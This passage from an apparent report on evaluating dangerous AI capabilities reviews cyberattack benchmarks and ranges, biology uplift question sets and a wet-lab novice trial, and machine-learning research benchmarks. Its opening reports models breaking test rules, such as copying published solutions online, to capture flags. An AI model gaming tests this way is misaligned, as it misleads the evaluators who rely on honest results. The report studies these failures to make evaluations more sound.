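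Milner and colleagues tried a simple automatic check for shortcuts, based on the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28% of the properly won flags and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it could not tell them apart. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and a lucky find in another. A program can therefore confirm that the flag is right, but a person or another model has to read the whole record to tell whether the flag is evidence of an attack.

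Government testers have seen the same behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for rule-breaking in its cyber tests tried to break the rules at least sometimes. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published results to exclude successes achieved this way. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its Cybench records and found only four cases in which a model had used a solution from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

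Shortcuts produce false passes, so they do not undermine an inability claim. Some of these passes are partly genuine, since a real intruder would also use a secret that someone had left exposed. But two of the runs that Milner and colleagues describe in detail show that a broken test can also produce a false failure. In both, a network fault prevented the model from reaching the target. One model found a published solution online, and the other produced the flag without running the program it was supposed to examine. A model that had kept to the intended task would have failed, and the score would have counted this against its ability.

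### Repairing a known flaw and finding a new one

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference it makes when testers do part of the work for a model. It used 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects. In the easier version of each task, the agent receives an input that crashes the program and a record of the crash, and has to repair the flaw. In the end-to-end version, the agent receives only the code and the tools to build and run it. The agent must find a flaw, prove it by making the program crash, and repair it without breaking anything else. Software checks each stage.

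| Model | Repairs a flaw it is shown | Finds a flaw and proves it | Finds, proves and repairs a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First 615 tasks* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| *All 920 tasks* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |

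Each run had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. Among the older models, Opus 4.5 had the best repair score, but it had the worst end-to-end score because it found fewer flaws. Between the two generations, the best repair score rose by 5 points, while the best end-to-end score nearly tripled. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks differ, but a developer who had tracked only repair would have seen almost none of this progress.

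Multiplying a model's scores on the separate stages gives roughly the share of tasks it completes here, though the estimate is a little low for the newer models. GPT-5.4 found a flaw in 67.9% of tasks and repaired 87.1% of the flaws it was shown, which multiplies to 59%, but it completed 65.9% of tasks. Perhaps the flaws a model can find for itself are also easier for it to repair.

The definition of success made a much larger difference. Shi and colleagues gave credit for any real flaw that an agent found and repaired, but they also checked whether the repair removed the flaw on record for that task. By that stricter test, Opus 4.5 would have scored 7.6% instead of 19.2%, and GPT-5.4 would have scored 22.2% instead of 65.9%. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes would have been marked as failures. These would be false fails, because an attacker seldom cares which flaw lets them in.

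The end-to-end version is still not a cyberattack, because it follows the work of a defender and because making a program crash falls far short of controlling it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a gap of this kind in Claude Opus 5, which had become better at identifying flaws but was substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

CyberGym-E2E also covers only flaws in how C and C++ programs handle memory. Shi and colleagues chose these flaws partly because they cause many serious security problems and partly because software can reliably detect the resulting crash. Mistakes in a program's logic and many flaws in websites cause no such crash, so CyberGym-E2E leaves them out. This is a mild case of gradability bias, and a model could fail these tasks but be good at finding the flaws they omit.

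### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

To test longer attacks, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a planned route through them. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, then raised the estimate to 20. The other, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. In both, the attacker begins with access to the network.

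| Results published in 2026 | Models | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 | No complete run; best run 22 of 32 steps | No complete run; at most 3 of 7 steps |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | No complete run |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No complete run |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

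*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported the earliest results, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the May results. Digital Today reported GPT-5.5's initial count of two successes. It also reported that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%.

Ten attempts are too few to reliably detect small differences in ability. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of ten-attempt comparisons, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The change on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck. If the April version had also made ten attempts, with a true success rate of 30%, it would have failed all ten only about 3% of the time.

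As of April, Mythos Preview had failed the industrial range, but the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in a part of the range that consists of ordinary IT. AISI drew no conclusion about that skill. A model working alone on that network must get through the IT part to complete the attack. But an attacker might get through it by other means, such as help from an employee, and need the model only for the rest. To find out whether the model could do the rest, testers would have to start it beyond the point where it got stuck.

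By May, even the narrower claim that Mythos Preview could not complete the range was false. The later version was a new checkpoint, another saved state of the same model from its development. AISI concluded that a model can improve markedly without a new release. An inability claim must therefore specify the exact version tested, and it lapses when the developer changes the model. This corresponds to the step in the standard argument, as Clymer and colleagues wrote it out, that requires the system to keep failing for as long as it is in use.

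Counting completed steps gave earlier warning than counting complete runs. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, so its pass rate was zero, the same as GPT-4o's. But it averaged 16 of the 32 steps with AISI's full budget, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish for anyone to download. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the top stage, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target, while the strongest models reached it on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so the planned route through that network evidently does not require the skill that ExploitBench measures.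 This is a counterexample to the argument that a model cannot attack a company if it fails all 41 tasks.

Short tasks can also overstate how well a model would carry out a longer attack. AISI found that GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model. When a model stops partway through a range, AISI cannot tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The difference matters for an inability claim because better scaffolding or a human partner might make up for poor planning.

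### How much the model may spend

Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model may use on each attempt. These limits mattered little with earlier models, which usually stopped making progress long before reaching them. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with Irregular showing that the limits do affect results for models released since November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

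A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person would take. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million limit that AISI uses for some of its short tasks, even the models that usually complete the range would have failed every time. A low limit also shortens AISI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

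AISI keeps the lower token limit so that it can compare models over time, but says the limit understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. If a model scores below a threshold only because it ran out of tokens, the score cannot support an inability claim, since an attacker can buy more tokens.

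The extra tokens are cheap. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The non-expert attacker in the template by Goemans and colleagues had $1,000, which would pay for 11 such runs. If a model at that price completed the attack one time in ten, and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 69% chance of at least one success.

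Assessors can check whether a budget limit is distorting the result by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the limit, the model may complete more tasks with a larger budget. On CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5 completed 0.4% of the tasks with $1 each, 11.0% with $5, 19.2% with $10 and 34.1% with no cost limit. Sonnet 4.5 hardly improved between $5 and $10, going from 10.4% to 10.6%, but its total rose to 15.4% when Shi and colleagues restarted its failed tasks with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong. They report that without such guidance, a task that fails once nearly always fails again. So a flat curve shows that more spending alone won't help, but other changes, such as feedback on failed attempts, still might.

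None of this is a reason to doubt the earlier verdict on GPT-4o. Given 10 million tokens, far more than most tests allowed at the time, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones.

### RAND's two studies

RAND, an American research organisation, used the same capture-the-flag challenges in two studies and got very different results. In the earlier study, people had eight hours and the help of the leading chatbots of August 2025. According to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and even participants with a technical background or some knowledge of security almost never solved the harder challenges.

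For the later study, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running it supplied no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process hung.

Two things changed between the studies. The models were newer, and the model now did the work instead of advising a person.

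| | Leading models of August 2025 | Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the work and a chatbot advises | People almost never solved the harder challenges | No result |
| The model does the work and a person starts it | No result | The agent solved every challenge |

RAND's studies don't show how much each change contributed, because two of the four combinations are missing. Other tests suggest that both the model and the setup matter. When AISI kept the budget and the task the same, average progress on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6. When Shi and colleagues kept the model and the budget the same, Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of the end-to-end tasks in Claude Code but only 5.4% in OpenHands, another agent program, which used up tokens by reading whole files. But both comparisons are between agents, so neither measures the effect of removing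 the person from the work, which may have been the largest change at RAND.

The answer affects how to judge the 2025 result. If the newer models account for most of the difference, the earlier study was right about the models of its time, but its conclusion became outdated within months. If the setup accounts for most of it, the models already had the ability in August 2025 and the participants could not bring it out, so an inability claim based on their failure would have been false from the start. RAND could largely settle this by running the August 2025 models as agents, if they are still available, and the later study suggests that this would cost very little.

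The earlier result was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and a study in which almost everyone fails has little chance of detecting that AI helps. The challenges may have been too hard to show any benefit short of a complete solution. The later result is also flawed, because not every run was a fresh attack. One model saved time and money by using the progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

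### Targets that fight back

A developer might still claim that the strongest models cannot break into well-defended systems. AISI's ranges do not test this, because they have no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI said in both April and May 2026 that it was working on defended ranges, but as of 25 November its public list of posts showed no results from one.

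*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that capture-the-flag-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability. One of the test sets it lists, PACEbench (2025), protects some targets with a firewall that filters web traffic. Every agent scored zero on those targets, but the agents of 2025 were much weaker than today's.

More recently, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's model had a 100% average success rate on Irregular's separate challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. The model scored 52% on challenges in evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%, and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. A developer looking for a failure could have based an inability claim on those results, but OpenAI rated the model Critical. Campus Technology's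 *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that this rating means the model can, with suitable tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in multiple "well-protected systems" without a person directing each step. Irregular's "fully hardened" targets may have been better protected than those systems, so the two findings need not conflict. Together they show how much an inability claim about defended systems depends on the strength of the defences.

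Real defences also have gaps. In July 2026, AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud system. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Specialists directed the search, so the exercise does not show what a model could do alone or with a novice directing it. But the claim that a model cannot defeat good defences is less reassuring if even a security-minded organisation has overlooked a way in.

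Some newer tests include a degree of defence. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has simulated employees who may fall for a deception and monitoring software that responds to the attacker, and Anthropic now reports results on it. But David Slater, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven security testing, told Axios in July 2026 that current tests cover "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*).

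Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A program could still check whether the attacker reached the objective. But a model might fail because the defenders were unusually good, and might still beat the staff of an ordinary company.

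## What do biology question sets show about help with laboratory work?

Testers can let a model attempt a cyberattack because it takes place on computers, but making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and a chatbot can only advise the person who does it. In biology, developers who claim inability therefore usually mean that the model provides no uplift, so a novice with the model would get no further than a novice with the internet. Developers have mostly supported such claims with written questions. Ho and Berg found that three published question sets were the most common in developers' reports in mid-2025.

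| Question set | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Textbook-style knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons | Practical work of any kind |
| LAB-Bench | Desk work in biology research, such as reading papers and figures, working with DNA sequences and spotting errors in written procedures | Dangerous biology in particular, and the mistakes people really make |
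| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Diagnosing failed virology experiments from text and images, including know-how that people rarely write down | Carrying out the remedy, and noticing the problem in the first place |

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) was designed to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models, and Ho and Berg think many of its questions resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench is closer to daily research, but in one part of it the question writers planted errors in published procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that the planted errors resemble real ones, and an attacker could look up the correct procedure anyway. They consider VCT the most informative of the three because its writers aimed for practical relevance and for questions that an internet search would not answer.

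None of the three sets requires anyone to handle equipment, obtain materials or keep a project going for weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts wrote the questions in technical language. A novice using a model may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong.

### When low scores were enough

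For a few years these gaps did not matter much, because models did worse than experts on biology questions and companies could use this to help rule out risk, as Righetti recalls in his article for METR. That argument soon stopped working. On most of the public sets that Ho and Berg plotted, models went from below human experts in early 2023 to clearly above them by mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on VCT and did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on the protections it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out this capability, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 had it. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified.

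However, a low VCT score is weaker evidence of inability than it appears. Under the test's all-or-nothing scoring, experts who can certainly do laboratory work get almost four questions in five wrong. A model that scores 15% may know as much as some working virologists, so the raw score supports an inability claim only if it is far below the experts' score.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described VCT as saturated because the model had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg object that the best score at the time was still under 44%, which left plenty of room to rank models. They are right about ranking, but once a model passes the expert average, a developer can no longer base an argument on the model doing worse than experts, even if its score is still far from 100%.

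### Novices at a computer

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether models that do well on such questions also help novices. In the first, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten of them, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically each did one longer task, with or without AI.

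Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The effect varied a great deal between tasks.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
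|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A programming task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | No figure |
| Long-form virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | No figure |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. This result is less impressive because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, while the experts had at most 30. But even with the extra time, someone with a degree in film or English would need a lot of help to match a virologist on virology questions.

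The novices with AI scored lower than the models did alone, with 42.2% against 60.5% on LAB-Bench and 25.3% against 49.2% on a test of molecular biology. Refusals do not seem to explain the gap, since about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. An assessor who used the novices' scores to measure what the models could do would have greatly underestimated the models.

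### The task on which AI made no difference

The long-form virology task was the only one of the eight sets on which novices with AI did not do better. It was also the longest and the most like a project, with a period of reading followed by six design exercises in sequence, taking up to 13 hours. The way Zhang and colleagues ran the task makes it hard to conclude from this result that AI helps with questions but not with projects.

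The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper on the method. This changed the task from finding the right approach to reading about it, and they suspect it removed most of the advantage AI would have given. The groups were also small, with 15 participants listed for the task, so a gap of five percentage points means little. The group with AI did better on one part of the task and worse on three. The result shows only that AI gave no measurable help to people who already had the right paper.

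The instructions for the last exercise accidentally left out a section that three of its ten scoring criteria depended on, so Zhang and colleagues marked people on the other seven but marked the models working alone on all ten. Two of the four models also refused most or all of the exercises and received zeros. These two problems may explain why novices with AI scored higher on this task than the average model working alone. Neither affects the comparison between the two groups of novices, who had the same instructions and were marked on the same seven criteria.

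### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The second study was the trial Righetti helped run with Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to two groups. The 76 people in the first group had only the internet, while the 77 in the second also had the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

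The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and nobody taught them. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Together, these tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless and cannot reproduce by itself. The success rates for the separate tasks are from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a short account of the trial for general readers.

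| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The P-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

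Hong and colleagues also broke the four main tasks down into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is much weaker evidence than the same result from 22 separate experiments, because the same people did all the steps and had to finish the early steps of a task before the later ones. A group that got ahead early in a task could stay ahead at every later step. In a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

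In this trial, the success rates on single tasks would have wrongly predicted how many people succeeded at all three core tasks. If success at each task were independent of the others, multiplying the rates in the table would give about 1% for the internet group and 2% for the AI group. The actual rates were several times higher, at least in the internet group, and the internet group did better than the AI group. Some of the gap between the predicted and actual rates arises because only people who had succeeded at growing cells could attempt to produce the virus. The rest is probably because a few able or persistent people succeeded at all three tasks.

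Hong and colleagues did not need anyone to judge whether a participant's work was good. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from measured it with laboratory instruments and compared the result with a threshold. (The team lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial, but before learning which samples came from which group.) The question sets therefore leave out the eight weeks of work that produce the result, not a result that is hard to score.

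### High scores did not carry over

Active Site chose the models for the trial partly because they did well on VCT and on parts of LAB-Bench. The models did not make novices much more successful in the laboratory, at least not by enough for a trial of this size to detect, although a developer could have argued from those scores that they would. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can outscore experts on the parts of laboratory work that a computer can mark without helping a beginner much with the whole task.

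*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports that Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53 in Anthropic's written planning exercise. Opus 4 was also among the models available in the laboratory trial. Both tests had human participants, so including a human user is not enough to make a written exercise predict laboratory results.

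This lesson is about false alarms, because high scores had suggested more danger than the trial found. Claims of inability instead rely on inferring from a poor result that there is no danger, and the trial supports that inference less than its headline suggests.

### Why the trial does not show inability

So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned it that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. RAND's first study of novices and hacking had the same weakness.

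After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their success, but a fivefold effect is very unlikely. The trial is decent evidence against a dramatic effect when novices like these use those models, but only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

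The trial's result has an important limit. Righetti observes that a trial like this measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. Some participants barely used the models over the eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the trial, the AI group came to think less of the help they were getting, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

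Participants who used the models more heavily were no more successful at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have been enough. This doesn't rule out that better use would have helped, since people who were stuck may have asked more questions. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the models could enable.

The trial measured uplift, and it is not evidence that beginners cannot do this kind of biology. Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks without a teacher, and five of those nine did so without AI.

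### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on skills no chatbot can teach, while others thought the models had just not been good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), part of a joint team from SecureBio and RAND, investigated this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* using the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on a decision that required no manual skill. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and a suitable method of joining them.

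Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, only 29 were attempting something that could have worked. According to their notebooks, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used a wrong method. The original count overstated how many knew what to do. It recorded 56 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of them right. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the manual stage was 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

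The original count credited people with a choice they had not made, which in effect produced false passes. The error made the failures look like a problem with the novices' manual skill rather than the advice. A developer who believed the original count would expect better models to make little difference, and could wrongly reuse the trial as evidence that later models are safe.

The 41% success rate is probably higher than the others would have achieved with good advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at manual work. Of those 29 people, 17 still failed. The reanalysis suggests that bad advice was an important but partial cause of the failures.

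Active Site had selected the models partly for their results on LAB-Bench questions about this kind of work, but the novices asked different questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poorly written prompts much worse than models from 2026 do. They also found that the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They think a new trial could find greater uplift. If so, the 2025 result is no longer good evidence about current models.

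### What the forecasters expected

Seventy-seven people predicted the trial's outcome for the Forecasting Research Institute before they knew the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
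|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though with only 17 of them the comparison is noisy. At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four, so the forecasters clearly overestimated the success rate. But the relative effect implied by their two medians, a 2.25-fold increase in success with AI, is within the range that Hong and colleagues could not exclude.

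Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By Parry and colleagues' own figures, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the paper says that most revised theirs down slightly.

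That modest response to a surprising result was sensible, given how little the trial could exclude. The forecasters would have reacted more to a large effect. They put the outbreak risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those predictions look low given the later reanalysis, which the forecasters did not have.

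### Hands-on skill and equipment

The most sceptical view of AI and biological weapons is that question sets test the wrong thing altogether. Ho and Berg describe two versions of this view. The first is about tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people find hard to put into words, especially physical skill that comes from practice. Even a perfect explanation of a technique from a model does not give anyone that skill. The second is about infrastructure. Virologists point out that the work requires well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

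If the sceptics are right, a high score on VCT is weak evidence of danger, and developers can argue for inability without relying on scores, because the whole capability requires something that no chatbot can supply. Ho and Berg agree that the tests of 2025 did not address either objection and that only physical trials could. But they note that expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that much tacit knowledge is not physical. Knowing what a failed experiment probably means is hard to write down, but it isn't a manual skill, and VCT was an attempt to test it. As for infrastructure, many people already have access to a laboratory, and some who worry about the risk doubt that an attacker would need a conventional one.

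In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that people who call all of this "tacit knowledge" treat several small barriers and a few big ones as one large barrier. As evidence that beginners can learn, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a synthetic biology competition each year.

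Those students had teachers, so their results are weak evidence about someone working alone. The laboratory trial is a better test, and it partly supports both sides. With only the internet, 78% of participants learned to measure out liquids accurately and 55% kept cells alive and growing, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. This fits the claim that basic skills are within reach. On the harder tasks, fewer than one in five succeeded in either group, and few people completed every task. Those results support the sceptics, although the reanalysis suggests that wrong advice caused some of the failures.

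The trial provides almost no evidence about access to equipment, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials. Participants also never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. Even a high success rate would therefore not have answered the infrastructure objection. Ho and Berg had warned in advance that a trial could overestimate the danger in this way. They had also warned that it could underestimate the danger, because real attackers may have more time and determination than paid volunteers.

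Machines may eventually supply some of the missing skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and direct the instruments that carry it out. A user of such a laboratory needs less practical expertise. But people built it, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. Turner notes that the study does not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work. So far, AutoDNA shows little more than that laboratory work may not always have to be done by people.

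### Trials before and since

The Active Site trial had few predecessors. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. The first found no evidence of uplift and the second leaned in favour of AI, but both were too small to support an inability claim.

In November 2026, Reflection AI said that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models. For the release of Beam, it relied on a small written exercise in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a virus. An expert marked each plan against 14 features that a workable one should have. The company acknowledged that the exercise did not measure laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work. One participant in the Kimi group scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total, so the group's average mostly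 reflects that person's score.

Question sets are also becoming more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same month, introduced 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments. Earlier sets often used tidy figures from published papers, whereas daily laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Using raw data should make the scores a better guide to whether a model can interpret experimental results. The tasks do not test whether a beginner would run the experiment properly or show the model the right image.

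All of this evidence is about novices, and some critics think that is the wrong group to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Active Site trial, argues that help for experts matters more for the gravest risks and will come sooner. The argument has some force. The novices in the trial were held back partly by bad answers they could not detect and techniques they had never practised. Both obstacles would be much smaller for a trained biologist using the same models, who could also ask precise questions.

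## What do automatically scored machine-learning tasks show about AI research ability?

Developers also make inability claims about AI research, where the worry is that an AI system could help build more capable systems faster than anyone can test or control them. A developer may claim that its model cannot do research without people (automation), or that it cannot make existing researchers much faster (acceleration). These claims need different evidence, because a model with poor judgement about what to study could not replace a research team but might still double the team's speed.

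Machine learning is unusually easy to score because the work happens on computers and usually produces a model whose predictions a program can check. Between October 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI and METR released three sets of tasks that take advantage of this.

### Contests, optimisation and replication

OpenAI built MLE-bench from 75 past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. An agent gets the data and the contest description and has 24 hours on a computer with one graphics processor. A program then scores its predictions and ranks them against the human entrants' results. The usual score is the share of contests in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal, which in the largest contests means finishing in the top tenth. At launch in October 2024, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of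 contests, or 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each. In January 2026, an agent called ML-Master 2.0 reached 56%.

METR released RE-Bench a month after MLE-bench. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes it as seven AI research tasks that take people at least eight hours. In one, the agent has to make a training program run faster without changing its results. METR scores each attempt on a scale where 0 is the code the agent started with and 1 is a strong solution an expert prepared beforehand. At launch, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. An inability claim based on RE-Bench would therefore have depended on how much time METR allowed. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27,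 above the prepared solutions.

In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the authors' code. OpenAI worked with the authors to break the papers down into 8,316 checklist items, and a language model judges whether the agent has met each one. At launch, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, researchers who had PhDs or were studying for them scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

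### What the tasks leave out

In all three sets, somebody has already made the decisions that a research team would find hardest to delegate.

| Part of research | What the benchmarks supply instead |
|---|---|
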